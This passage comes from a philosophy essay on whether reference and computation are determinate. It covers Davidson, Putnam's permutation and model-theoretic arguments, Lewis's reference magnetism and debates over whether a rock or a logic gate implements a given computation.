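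The findings matter more to someone who has already rejected Quine's restriction to behaviour. If the way a child's mind picks out objects helps to determine what her words refer to, then the fact that it picks out whole pipe fittings supports Evans's view of "gavagai". Quine would have said this fact only explains why the translation "rabbit" comes naturally to us.

### Davidson's charity

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, changed the linguist's task. His *radical interpreter* tries to construct a theory that gives the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true. This is difficult because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "What a handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may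 use "yawl" for what we call ketches. We can't tell which from his remark alone.

Davidson's answer is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, as far as she can judge, and choose meanings accordingly. If the friend's eyesight is good and he calls every ketch a yawl, she should conclude that he uses the word differently. Davidson thought interpretation required charity. If she allowed that speakers might be wrong about nearly everything, a remark made as a rabbit passed would be no evidence that any word had to do with rabbits.

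Charity rules out many interpretations, but it can't distinguish between proxies. The shifted interpretation of "Tabitha sleeps" and its neighbours makes the same sentences true as the ordinary one, so a speaker is right equally often on both. Davidson accepted this, and gave the example of a world in which every object has exactly one shadow. We could take each name to refer to the shadow of the thing it usually names, and "is tall" to be true of the shadows of tall things. This didn't alarm him, because he thought the purpose of assigning references was to work out when whole sentences are true. He compared choosing between assignments to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

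If he is right, proxy interpretations are just relabellings, and we have no reason to ask which is correct. The comparison is convincing if we consider only which sentences are true, but less so to someone with Tabitha on her lap, who thinks the name refers to this cat and not to a dog in the next room. She can't defend that belief just by adding "Tabitha is on my lap" to the list of true sentences, because a proxy function will reinterpret that sentence too. She needs to explain what connects the name to the cat, apart from the truth of the sentences that contain it.

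## Can causes, theory or natural kinds fix reference?

The obvious connection between the name "Tabitha" and the cat is historical. Somebody looked at this cat, not at a dog in the next room, and named her. Putnam argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that appealing to such causes, or to other natural facts, can't settle what the name refers to. His argument relies on a reinterpretation that goes further than the one with the three animals.

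### Cats and cherries

The shift from Tabitha to Fido kept every true sentence true. But to understand "A cat is on a mat" is also to know when it would have been false, so perhaps the shifted interpretation would go wrong in situations that never came about. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam showed how to avoid this. He sorted possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) into three kinds, and defined two new words, "cat*" and "mat*":

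| Possible world | Cats* are | Mats* are | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on some mat, and some cherry is on some tree | cherries | trees | true | true |
| Some cat is on some mat, and no cherry is on any tree | cats | mats | true | true |
| No cat is on any mat | cherries | quarks | false | false |

In a world of the first kind, the starred sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree. In the second, it is true because a cat is on a mat. In the third, it is false because no cherry is ever on a quark, a particle much smaller than an atom. Every possible world is of one of these kinds, so the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, let cats* be quarks in the third case, which also works as long as no cat* is on a mat*.

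The actual world is of the first kind. If "cat" meant cat* and "mat" meant mat*, people who said "A cat is on a mat" would be talking about cherries and trees, and the sentence would be true in exactly the same circumstances as now.

If we reinterpreted only two words, other sentences about cats would be true in different circumstances. Putnam therefore proved a general result by reinterpreting every name and predicate at once. The proof about proxy functions in the last section works within each possible world, and the function can differ from world to world. Putnam showed that we could fix the truth conditions of every sentence in the language, meaning the circumstances in which each is true, and still leave open what the words refer to.

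In everyday language, two sentences can have the same truth conditions although their parts differ in meaning. Abbott and Hauser give the example of "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim". We can tell "taller" from "shorter" by looking at other sentences, such as "Kim is taller than Sally" with one word replaced. We can't do this in Putnam's construction, because it shifts the interpretation of every sentence.

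Whether something is a cat* depends on what is happening elsewhere. A cherry on a kitchen table would stop being a cat* if the last cherry still on a tree fell while a cat was on a mat somewhere. Putnam argued that this is no reason to reject "cat*", because a person who started with the starred words would have the same complaint about ours. Goodman had made much the same argument about "grue".

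### A theory that cannot be false

Quine had accepted that reference was unsettled. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam did not. He thought this radical indeterminacy was absurd, and wanted to show that his opponents were committed to it. They were *metaphysical realists*, who think the world is as it is whatever anyone believes, so that even a theory that passes every test we could ever apply might be false. Putnam, in *Realism and Reason*, published in 1977, argued against them with what became known as the *model-theoretic argument*. It runs roughly as follows:

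1. Take a theory that is consistent, agrees with every observation and is as simple and elegant as anyone could want.
2. Because it is consistent, it has a *model*, which is a collection of objects together with an assignment of referents to words that makes all the theory's sentences true. The objects might be numbers.
3. If the world contains enough things, we can pair them with the objects in the model and carry the assignment across. The words now refer to things in the world, and every sentence of the theory is true.
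4. Nothing determines what we refer to except our intention that the theory should come out true, and this assignment satisfies that intention.
5. So the theory is true, and the realist is wrong to say that it might be false.

A proxy function keeps true sentences true, whereas step 3 can make false sentences true. In the world of Tabitha, Fido and Polly, only Tabitha is asleep, so the theory that exactly two things are asleep is false. Reinterpreting "asleep" to apply to Fido and Polly makes the theory true. No assignment can make "There are at least four things" true in that world, because its words concern only identity and number, which the argument does not reinterpret.

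In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) noticed that the argument proves more than Putnam claimed. Step 3 doesn't use the assumption that the theory is a good one, so any consistent theory would be true in a large enough world, including a flat-earth theory. Lewis thought we know in advance that this conclusion is false, and that the interesting question is which step is wrong.

Lewis blames step 4, and explains why it is attractive. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. If she suspects a couple, she can introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together for the two people who did these things and are related in a certain way. Such names refer to whatever makes the detective's theory true, or comes closest. This works because words like "murder" already have referents, so her theory is wrong about the couple if nobody fits it. *Global descriptivism*, as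 Lewis calls it, is the view that our whole vocabulary gets its referents in the same way, from our total theory of the world. But then there are no older words to restrict the choice, so nearly any world will contain things that fit the theory. Lewis concludes that something besides the truth of our theories must restrict what words refer to.

### Causes and "just more theory"

Many philosophers think the missing restriction is causal. Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name refers to the person or thing at the start of a chain of uses. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it. People who used the name "Gödel" would still have been talking about Gödel, not Schmidt, because they learned the name through a chain of speakers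 going back to people who knew Gödel. On a theory like this, "cat" can't refer to cherries, since cherries had no part in how people came to use the word.

Putnam thought a causal theory of reference was worth having, and had helped to develop one, but he objected that adding it to everything else we believe "is just adding more theory". Suppose a shifted interpretation pairs each cat with a cherry and leaves people and their utterances alone. The word "causes" is also reinterpreted, so that it applies to a cherry and an utterance whenever the cat paired with that cherry caused the utterance. "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" is then true on the shifted interpretation, although it is about cherries. Every other sentence in the causal theory also stays true when reinterpreted in this way.

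The standard reply, given by the philosopher Michael Devitt and by Lewis, is that the realist requires an interpretation to obey the restriction on reference, whatever that restriction is. An interpretation can make a description of the restriction true and still violate the restriction itself. A plant grows towards the light even if nobody has settled what the word "light" refers to, and causes could connect a word to cats in the same way.

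This reply is right about what a causal theory claims. Putnam could still ask what the word "causes" refers to in the statement of that theory, and if the realist answers by appealing to causes again, Putnam can repeat the question. Lewis grants that the realist can't win under those rules. Anyone arguing with a sceptic about logic would also lose under them, and Lewis thinks this shows only that being right is different from winning a debate.

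Putnam's better answer was to ask why causation should be the relation that matters. The shifted relation between cherries and utterances also exists, and it also connects each word to a class of things. He thought that only speakers could make one of these relations count as reference, and wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". Lewis agreed that reference could not be fixed if it depended on speakers in this way, because anything they decided or stipulated would be one more sentence to interpret. But he denied that people choose how reference works.

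The causal theory therefore requires a metaphysical fact, which nobody established, that reference follows causes and not some other relation. It may require more if Putnam was right about causation. In *Why There Isn't a Ready-Made World* (1982), he imagined a pressure cooker that explodes because its valve has stuck. It also would not have exploded if there had been a hole elsewhere in its wall, but nobody says that the solid metal there caused the explosion. We single out the valve because we expect valves to open. When somebody says "cat", the complete cause includes the cat, the light, her eyes and the parents who taught her the word. If singling out the cat depends on our interests too, then causes can't fix what we are thinking about unless what we are thinking about already helps to select the cause. A realist has to answer that some causes of an utterance are special regardless of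 anyone's interests.

A causal theory of reference leaves some reinterpretations open. Whenever a rabbit causes somebody to say "gavagai", a stage of the rabbit does too. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, thinks that permutation arguments like Putnam's fail against a causal theory, but that Quine's argument about rabbit parts may still work. The causal theory also gives wrong answers in some cases. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" seems to have begun as a name for part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island. The causal chain leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island. A causal theory also explains little about words like "very", "of" or "seven".

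Lewis preferred to put causal information into the descriptions we associate with words, for example that beeches are the trees that lead us to say "beech". This handles some of the awkward cases, but such descriptions are just more theory, so he had to look elsewhere for the restriction.

### Natural referents

Lewis found a constraint on reference in the things that words refer to. He borrowed the idea from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not a realist himself. Among the countless classes of things, a few are natural, meaning that their members are objectively alike, and the rest are miscellaneous. Lewis proposed that natural classes are more eligible than others to be what words refer to. Philosophers now usually call this proposal *reference magnetism*, because it treats natural classes as if they attracted words.

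Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis ranks the silver things, the metal things, the green things and the grue things in descending order, but even the grue things rank far above most classes. The most eligible properties are those that physics treats as fundamental, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the fewer steps we need to define them from these. Defining cats takes many steps, but defining an arbitrary collection would take many more. Objects also vary in eligibility. Lewis's example is the thing made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow, his left shoe and the ink in the sentence he is writing. It is a poor candidate for reference, but he still refers to it in that sentence.

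He can do so because he weighs naturalness against fit with what people say and believe. Lewis gives no formula, but an invented scoring system shows how the balance might work. Each interpretation's score is the number of uses that would be mistaken under it plus the length of the definition it needs, and the lowest score wins. Suppose that ten out of every thousand uses of "gold" are about pyrite, or fool's gold, and that uses of "jade" are split evenly between two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

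| Word | Interpretation | Mistaken uses | Length of definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gold" | the element | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| "gold" | the element and pyrite | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| "jade" | jadeite | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| "jade" | jadeite and nephrite | 0 | 80 | 80 |

"Gold" refers to the element, and people who apply it to pyrite are wrong. "Jade" refers to both minerals, because the gain in naturalness from choosing one would not outweigh five hundred mistakes. The proposal therefore allows for error, which is difficult for a theory based only on speakers' dispositions. But the outcome depends on how much weight mistakes get relative to naturalness. If each mistaken use carried a ten-point penalty, the totals for "gold" would be 120 and 60, and the word would cover pyrite. Lewis accepts that this weighting is vague and that some moderate indeterminacy will remain.

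Naturalness easily rules out cats* as the referent of "cat". The two interpretations fit use equally well, but a definition of "cat*" has to mention cats, mats, cherries and trees, so it must be longer than a definition of "cat". This holds even for a speaker who grew up with the starred words, because Lewis measures the length of definitions written in terms of fundamental physical properties, whatever vocabulary the speaker starts with.

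Lewis's appeal to eligibility doesn't exclude rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts, which he thought were only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Simplicity may not exclude them either. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) constructs a scheme in which nouns refer to parts of things, and claims that it is structurally as simple as the ordinary one. Suppose "gavagai" applies to any undetached part that makes up 99% of a rabbit. Evans's counterexample to Quine, a brown rabbit with a white tail, then fails because the tail is much too small to qualify. Counting is still awkward because one rabbit has many such parts, so a translator has to adjust "one" and "same".

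### Is naturalness objective?

Lewis's proposal requires the world to divide into kinds regardless of how anyone classifies it. Putnam called this "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that he did not mind sounding medieval, and that physicists claim to discover which properties are special. He asked what physicists would have found out when they discovered charge if every way of classifying things were as good as any other.

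This is a good defence of charge, but the proposal also needs an objective measure of how far cats are from charge. The length of a definition depends on the notation as well as on the basic predicates, and some ways of writing logic are much more compact than others. The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing notation, but the limit may be too loose to rank two interpretations of a single word. Theodore Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), argues that logical notions can also be more or less natural. That might fix the notation, but we would have to accept that the world favours certain logical symbols as well as certain properties.

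Even if naturalness is objective, it isn't obvious why it should affect what anybody means. It could look like a rule that Lewis added only to get the answer he wanted. Williams defends the rule by deriving it from Lewis's account of scientific laws. Lewis held that a law of nature is just something that belongs to the best theory of the particular events that happen. Suppose physicists add to a perfect theory a claim about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so both theories fit every event equally well. The shorter theory is better because it is simpler, so the added claim is not a law.

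But a physicist could invent a predicate F that applies to everything if the whole theory is true and to nothing if it isn't. "Something is F" would then be a complete physical theory in three words. To prevent this, Lewis requires that we write theories in terms of fundamental properties before we compare their lengths. The three-word theory then becomes very long, because F has to be defined in those terms. We can also treat an interpretation of a language as a theory, whose data are facts about how people use whole sentences. If the correct interpretation is the best theory of those data, and we measure simplicity in the same way, then interpretations that assign more natural properties are better because they are shorter when written in fundamental terms.

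The derivation explains why naturalness matters, but only to someone who thinks that simplicity helps to make a theory true. Most of us treat a theory's simplicity as at best evidence for facts that hold whether or not the theory is simple. A critic can say that what Jones means by "cat" is one of those facts, so it should not depend on how briefly a theorist can describe it.

### When numbers win

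Williams then uses the derivation to argue against Lewis. If the simplest interpretation is the correct one, a deviant interpretation could be correct because it is simpler than the ordinary one. He calls his argument "Pythagorean", after the Greek philosophers who thought all things were numbers.

Suppose our total theory contains every true sentence about the three animals. Let "Tabitha" refer to the number 1, "Fido" to 2 and "Polly" to 3, and let a predicate apply to a number if the theory contains the sentence that combines the predicate with that number's name. "Sleeps" applies only to 1, because the theory contains "Tabitha sleeps" but no such sentence for Fido or Polly. "Chases" applies to the ordered pairs (2, 1) and (1, 3). Every sentence in the theory is then true, but about numbers instead of animals. A realistic theory doesn't contain a name for everything or an answer to every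 question, but logicians have a standard method for extending any consistent theory until it does.

The recipe's length depends on how long it takes to specify the theory's sentences, not on how complicated cats are, because it never mentions fur, muscles or molecules. The ordinary interpretation has to define "cat" in terms of fundamental physics. If ten thousand predicates each needed a definition a million symbols long, the ordinary interpretation would take ten billion symbols. If a hundred million were enough to specify the theory and the recipe, the deviant interpretation would be a hundred times shorter. It would also fit perfectly, so there would be no loss of fit to weigh against its brevity. This is worse for Lewis than Putnam's conclusion, because "cat" would definitely refer to numbers.

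Nobody knows whether our world is complicated enough and our theory simple enough for this to happen. But what "cat" refers to should hardly depend on how many symbols it takes to describe a cat in terms of quarks. Lewis could also give the interpreter richer data. In one version of his account, the data are a list of sentences that people take to be obviously true, which is all the recipe needs. In another, linguistic conventions pair each sentence with the circumstances in which speakers believe it. Numbers do not change when a cat leaves a mat, so a deviant interpretation would have to specify which numbers "cat" applies to in each possible world, and might then no longer be shorter than the intended one.

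Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers three ways to repair the proposal. *Macronaturalism* counts some large-scale kinds as natural, so that "cat" no longer needs a definition in terms of particles. This would rule out interpretations on which our words refer to numbers, but the world would have to contain many more privileged kinds than physics recognises. *Comparative naturalism* treats facts about which of two properties is more natural as basic, instead of explaining them by the length of definitions. *Parochial eligibility* uses a standard tied to creatures like us. That avoids the extravagant metaphysics, but the more the standard depends on how we think, the less it can explain what our thoughts are about.

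### Making sense of the speaker

Lewis said in *Putnam's Paradox* that it would be better to begin with what people believe and want, and that he was discussing words first only because Putnam did. Wolfgang Schwarz argued in *Against Magnetism* (2014) that there is no evidence Lewis ever thought naturalness directly fixed the meanings of words. Ten years before his reply to Putnam, Lewis had imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she first works out Karl's beliefs and desires, choosing those that he ought to have in his circumstances and that would give him good reasons for what he does, and only then interprets his sentences.

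Williams develops this approach in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He begins with perceptions and intentions, whose content depends on their biological function. The correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is then the one that makes her most reasonable, given what she perceives and does. Being reasonable includes being consistent, believing what the evidence supports, and caring about things worth caring about. Words get their content last, from conventions about which beliefs to express with them.

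This gives naturalness a less mysterious role. Suppose Jones has seen hundreds of green emeralds and expects the next one to be the same. She is reasoning well if her thought is about green but badly if it is about grue, assuming that grue is not a property we should project. The interpretation about green is therefore better, and we don't need to add a rule about eligible referents. The account also suggests why a thought about something as unnatural as money or Tuesday can be definite, since people have good reasons to think about both.

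Whether it excludes cats* depends on how finely we distinguish beliefs. "A cat is on a mat" and "a cat* is on a mat*" are true in the same worlds, so if a belief only divides possible worlds into those that fit it and those that don't, the two sentences express the same belief, and there is no rival to exclude. But suppose beliefs have parts, as sentences do. When Jones sees Tabitha on the mat, she has evidence about a cat. She has no evidence that any cherry is paired with a cat on a mat, and has probably never considered such pairings. An interpretation that gives her beliefs about cherries therefore makes her unreasonable.

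Williams's account requires facts about what it is reasonable to believe and want. Those facts can't depend on what people's thoughts represent, or the explanation would be circular. A grue speaker will also claim that it is reasonable to project grue, so Williams needs her to be wrong, not just different from us. Lewis's account relies on objective kinds in the world, while Williams's relies on objective principles of good reasoning. Many people accept such principles more readily than such kinds, but they are no easier to find in physics.

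The account also needs perceptions to have content before the rationalising starts. If Jones's visual experience could be about cherries, her beliefs about cherries would be reasonable after all. Adam Pautz, in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), starts with conscious experience instead of biological function. On his view, what it is like to see something already involves being presented with certain shapes and colours, and the interpreter has to respect that. This may be a firmer starting point, but it means accepting consciousness as an unexplained source of content.

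Rabbit stages are a harder case for both accounts. Jones sees a rabbit in her garden and expects it to come back tomorrow. On the rival interpretation, she sees a rabbit stage and expects a later stage of the same rabbit tomorrow. Her evidence supports both expectations equally, and either would be a good reason to fence the lettuces.

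## Does a physical system compute only one thing?

Ross's argument for an immaterial mind relied on the claim that physical facts never settle which function a machine computes. An engineer can examine a calculator more directly than anyone can observe whether Jones is thinking about rabbits or rabbit stages. But even after testing every component, the engineer still needs a rule for matching the calculator's physical states to numbers, and some philosophers have argued that such rules are far too easy to find.

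### What it is to implement a computation

Computer scientists usually describe a computation without mentioning what carries it out. One of their simplest descriptions is a *finite-state automaton*, a list of states with rules for moving from one to the next. An automaton might have two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads to A. The flashing indicator light on a car *implements* this automaton if A stands for on and B for off.

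A physical system implements an automaton if some mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states preserves the transitions. Suppose the mapping takes the physical state p to A, and A leads to B under the automaton's rules. Then p must cause the system to enter a state that the mapping takes to B. Such a mapping is a decoder, and it usually takes many physical states to the same automaton state. The atoms in an indicator bulb are probably never arranged in exactly the same way twice, but we count every arrangement in which the bulb shines as A.

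### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam exploited this freedom in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, applies the proof to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings change the rock slightly all the time, and Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore give the states it passes through in each minute a name of their own, from s1 to s7:

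| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Let a be the physical state of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let b be the state of being in s2, s4 or s6. If a maps to A and b maps to B, the rock runs through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. For an automaton that runs ABCABCA, we would group s1, s4 and s7 as A, s2 and s5 as B, and s3 and s6 as C. Putnam also argued that being in a caused the rock to enter b, because its state and the influences on it determined what it would do next.

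He was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in implementing the right automaton. If a rock implements every automaton, then the rock has a mind according to that theory. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, points out that this would be a problem for computer science too. People work hard to find faster algorithms for factoring large numbers into primes, but a rock would already be running the fastest and the slowest at the same time.

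The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He gave no method for finding the pattern. Shagrir reports that Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996, using a labelling in which the parts of the wall that serve as the computer's memory can change from moment to moment. Copeland thought this showed that the notion of implementation behind Searle's claim was too loose.

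Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could rule out the claim that a wall runs a program. His deeper objection was that nothing is a 0 or a 1 in itself. A voltage is a 0 only because someone treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whether or not anybody describes it that way.

### What the rock would have done

The state a looks about as artificial as grue, and a follower of Lewis could reject it as unnatural. Chalmers doesn't, because he doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states can rule out such cases. He objects instead that a rock lacks the tendencies needed to implement an automaton. If a system that implements one were in a state that maps to A, it would go on to a state that maps to B, however it had reached the first state. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that is not on Putnam's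 list.

The mapping also has to cover transitions that don't occur in a given run. Suppose the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, but this run never uses it. A real implementation still needs physical states for C and D, and it must be true that C would have led to D. Putnam's rock matches only the automaton's *trace*, the sequence of states in one run. Similarly, a recording of one side of a telephone call fits the conversation as long as the other person repeats exactly the same lines.

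Putnam anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals and objected that they depend on a vague notion of which possible situations are most similar to the actual one. Chalmers replies that he doesn't need to compare situations, because his condition covers all or nearly all of the situations in which the system is in the relevant state, as a law of nature would.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the claim that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This is weaker than Putnam's claim, and Chalmers can accept it because he holds that matching a trace is not enough to implement a program. By his definition, a machine may stop implementing a program if a technician cuts a wire that carries no current during a particular calculation, even though nothing that happens in the calculation changes. This is not strange as a claim about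 computation. A calculator with a disconnected 7 key no longer implements the whole program it was built to run, even though it still gets 2 + 2 right. It would be strange, however, if a machine's conscious experience depended on which program it implemented, a difficulty that Chalmers credits to Tim Maudlin.

### Clocks, dials and separate parts

Chalmers then shows that a slightly modified rock would pass his own test. It needs a clock, a part that runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states can map to A, B, A, B and so on, and with the dial at 2, they can map to C, D and whatever follows. Every rule of the automaton then corresponds to reliable physical transitions, including rules not used in the actual run. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every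 automaton that takes no input. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such automata are too simple to matter, because they can only follow fixed sequences of states and never respond to anything.

Adding inputs makes implementation harder, because the system must respond correctly to every sequence of inputs it might receive. Putnam claimed only that a system with the right input and output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers finds that this claim can be nearly true. Suppose a program tests whether a number is prime and then prints 0 whatever the answer. A device that prints 0 without testing anything behaves identically. If the device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different state. We can map each state to the stage the prime-testing program would have reached after the same inputs, so the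 device is testing for primes by the definition so far.

Chalmers blocks this by requiring the system to have parts that vary separately. Suppose an automaton counts from 0 to 7 and starts again. If each number is a single state, a rock with a clock implements the automaton. But a computer stores the number as three binary digits. The right-hand digit changes at every step, the middle one changes when the right-hand one is 1, and the left-hand one changes when both of the others are 1. Under the stricter definition, each digit needs its own region of the system, and these rules must hold for every combination of digits. If someone switched only the middle digit, the left-hand digit would still have to follow its rule at the next step. It is very unlikely that any three regions of a rock affect one another in this way, let alone the thousands of regions that WordStar would need.

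Chalmers's definition still admits a few false implementations. If every part of a system recorded the previous state of every other part, the system would again have enough distinct states to map to anything. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. No such system could exist for long in our universe, but Chalmers still thinks it should not count as an implementation. He leaves open exactly what further condition would exclude it. His definition may also be too strict, because real computers move data around in memory, so a digit may have no fixed region.

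Chalmers also concedes that everything implements some computation, since any object implements an automaton with one state that leads only to itself. He does not see this as a problem, because the wall may compute something trivial but it isn't running WordStar, and that does not depend on how anyone describes it.

### One gate, two functions

Ordinary electronic components show that a system can meet Chalmers's conditions for more than one interesting computation. A logic gate combines signals that stand for true and false. The output of an AND-gate is true only if both inputs are true, and the output of an OR-gate is true if at least one input is. Here is a gate that produces a high voltage unless both its inputs are low:

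| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

If high means true, this is an OR-gate. If low means true, it is an AND-gate. Engineers use both conventions.

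The difference between computing AND and computing OR can be only a matter of labelling. If an engineer swaps her labels, writing 0 for a high voltage and 1 for a low one, and changes her description to match, she still predicts the same voltages. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, a 2022 article, compares AND and OR with i and −i, the two square roots of −1, because swapping i and −i throughout algebra doesn't change its structure.

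Whether a gate computes OR or AND is more than a choice of labels when its voltages already stand for something. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate connected to pressure sensors on the left and right sides of an arm's grasping surface. In one arrangement, a high input means pressure on that side, and a high output means pressure on at least one side, so the gate computes OR. In the other, a low input means pressure on that side, and a low output means pressure on both sides, so the same gate computes AND. Someone who confused the two would be wrong about what the arm was responding to.

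Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call this *interpretative indeterminacy*. We agree about which physical states belong together, but can give the groups different meanings. Despite the name, the meanings may only be underdetermined by the physics of the gate, rather than indeterminate. Another of their examples is the slide rule, which works by adding lengths. Its makers mark the scales so that a length of x stands for a^x, for some fixed number a, so adding lengths multiplies numbers. If a is 2, laying a length of 1 next to a length of 2 gives a length of 3, which stands for 2 × 4 = 8.

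There have to be some limits on the interpretation. A machine that merely copies numbers could count as testing them for primality if the decoder translated every prime output as "yes" and every other output as "no". The decoder would then be doing all the work. (A similar problem arises for trained neural networks, since a theorem maps any network to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted.)

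### Three voltage levels

Shagrir describes a device in which the grouping of physical states is also open. It distinguishes low voltages (0–3 volts), middle voltages (4–6) and high voltages (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows are enough to describe it:

| Inputs | Output | Middle counts as 0, with low | Middle counts as 1, with high |
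|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose high voltages count as 1, low voltages count as 0, and 1 means true. The device then computes AND if middle voltages count as 0, and OR if they count as 1. Both groupings put neighbouring voltages together, much as real digital circuits do, whereas Putnam's groupings of the rock's states were gerrymandered. Every row of the table also holds whenever its inputs occur, so both computations satisfy Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals.

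Papayannopoulos and colleagues discuss a similar device whose two interpretations can't be related by swapping true and false, as AND and OR can. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If middle voltages count as 0, it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. If they count as 1, it computes OR. XOR is true for two of the four combinations of inputs and OR for three, so exchanging true and false can't turn one into the other. They call this *functional indeterminacy* because the device has more than one abstract organisation even before anyone says what its states mean.

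Two groupings can give the same function but different values for a particular run. Another of Shagrir's devices computes AND under both groupings. But when both inputs are middle voltages, it computes "false AND false is false" under one grouping and "true AND true is true" under the other.

Chalmers can say that such devices perform both computations. This is consistent and doesn't imply that a rock performs every computation, because it still excludes most functions. But people who explain how a sensor or a brain works usually name one function, and they think they could be wrong about which it is.

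### Is the voltage table the computation?

According to Shagrir, Joe Dewhurst argued in 2018 that we do not have to choose between AND and OR. On Dewhurst's view, the computation is the physical process that the table of voltages describes, and we can identify it without knowing what the voltages represent. We would need to know what they represent to say whether "AND" or "OR" is the description that fits.

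This makes the computation unique, but it distinguishes too many computations. A gate that works between 0 and 10 volts has a different table from one that works between 50 and 100, so the two would never compute the same thing. Neither would two phones whose components differed slightly. Dewhurst called this "a serious issue" and admitted he was unsure how to respond. He suggested that experts can tell which physical properties are relevant to a given explanation. Shagrir replies that if the relevant property is that a device computes AND, a computational description can pick out one of its functions after all.

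Dimitri Coelho Mollo tries to solve the problem by replacing the voltages with letters. The table then lists only the device's three kinds of state and how they combine, so a system of water pipes could carry out the same computation. A three-level device would still never compute the same thing as a two-level one. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because the three-level device can do more.

Shagrir finds it implausible that implementing an additional automaton must change what a system computes. He imagines a factory whose sensors all work by implementing the same automaton. Someone then discovers that a few of them also implement a second automaton, which plays no part in the sensing. It would be odd to say that those sensors had been performing a different computation all along.

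This dispute is partly about the word "computation". Everyone agrees about the voltages, and Dewhurst and Shagrir agree that a gate needs content to be an AND-gate. But the factory example gives a reason to prefer Shagrir's use of the word, because the automaton the sensors share explains their success.

As a compromise, Curtis-Trudel suggests that a system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed scheme for labelling its physical states, and that changing the scheme may change that identity. This resembles Quine's view that reference is relative to a translation manual. A biologist who wants to know what a group of neurons computes still has to find out which scheme to use.

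### Content or function?

Shagrir thinks that content determines the labelling. Suppose an engineer feeds the same two inputs into the AND/OR device and the XOR/OR device. If middle voltages count as 0, the combined circuit adds two binary digits. Given 1 and 1, the AND device outputs the first digit of the sum and the XOR device outputs the second, which makes 10, or two. If middle voltages count as 1, both devices act as OR-gates, and the output is 11. Now suppose a second circuit can only add. If people used both circuits for addition, we would say they compute the same thing and ignore the first circuit's ability to act as two OR-gates. If somebody later used the first circuit for a task that relied on the OR-gates, we would describe it differently.

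The voltages are the same under either description, so something else must determine which one applies. Shagrir argues that it is what the voltages stand for, and that the circuit adds when low and middle voltages both stand for zero and high voltages stand for one. He accepts that some changes in what voltages stand for leave the computation the same. If they stood for apples and oranges instead of zero and one, a device would still compute the same function as long as the same voltages shared a meaning.

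Using content to determine what a system computes works well for adders, because their users decide what the voltages mean. It is less helpful for brains. Many philosophers hoped to explain what thoughts are about partly by what the brain computes, and that explanation may be circular if content determines the computation. Shagrir sees little evidence that computation has to play this role, but he then has to explain the content of brain states in some other way.

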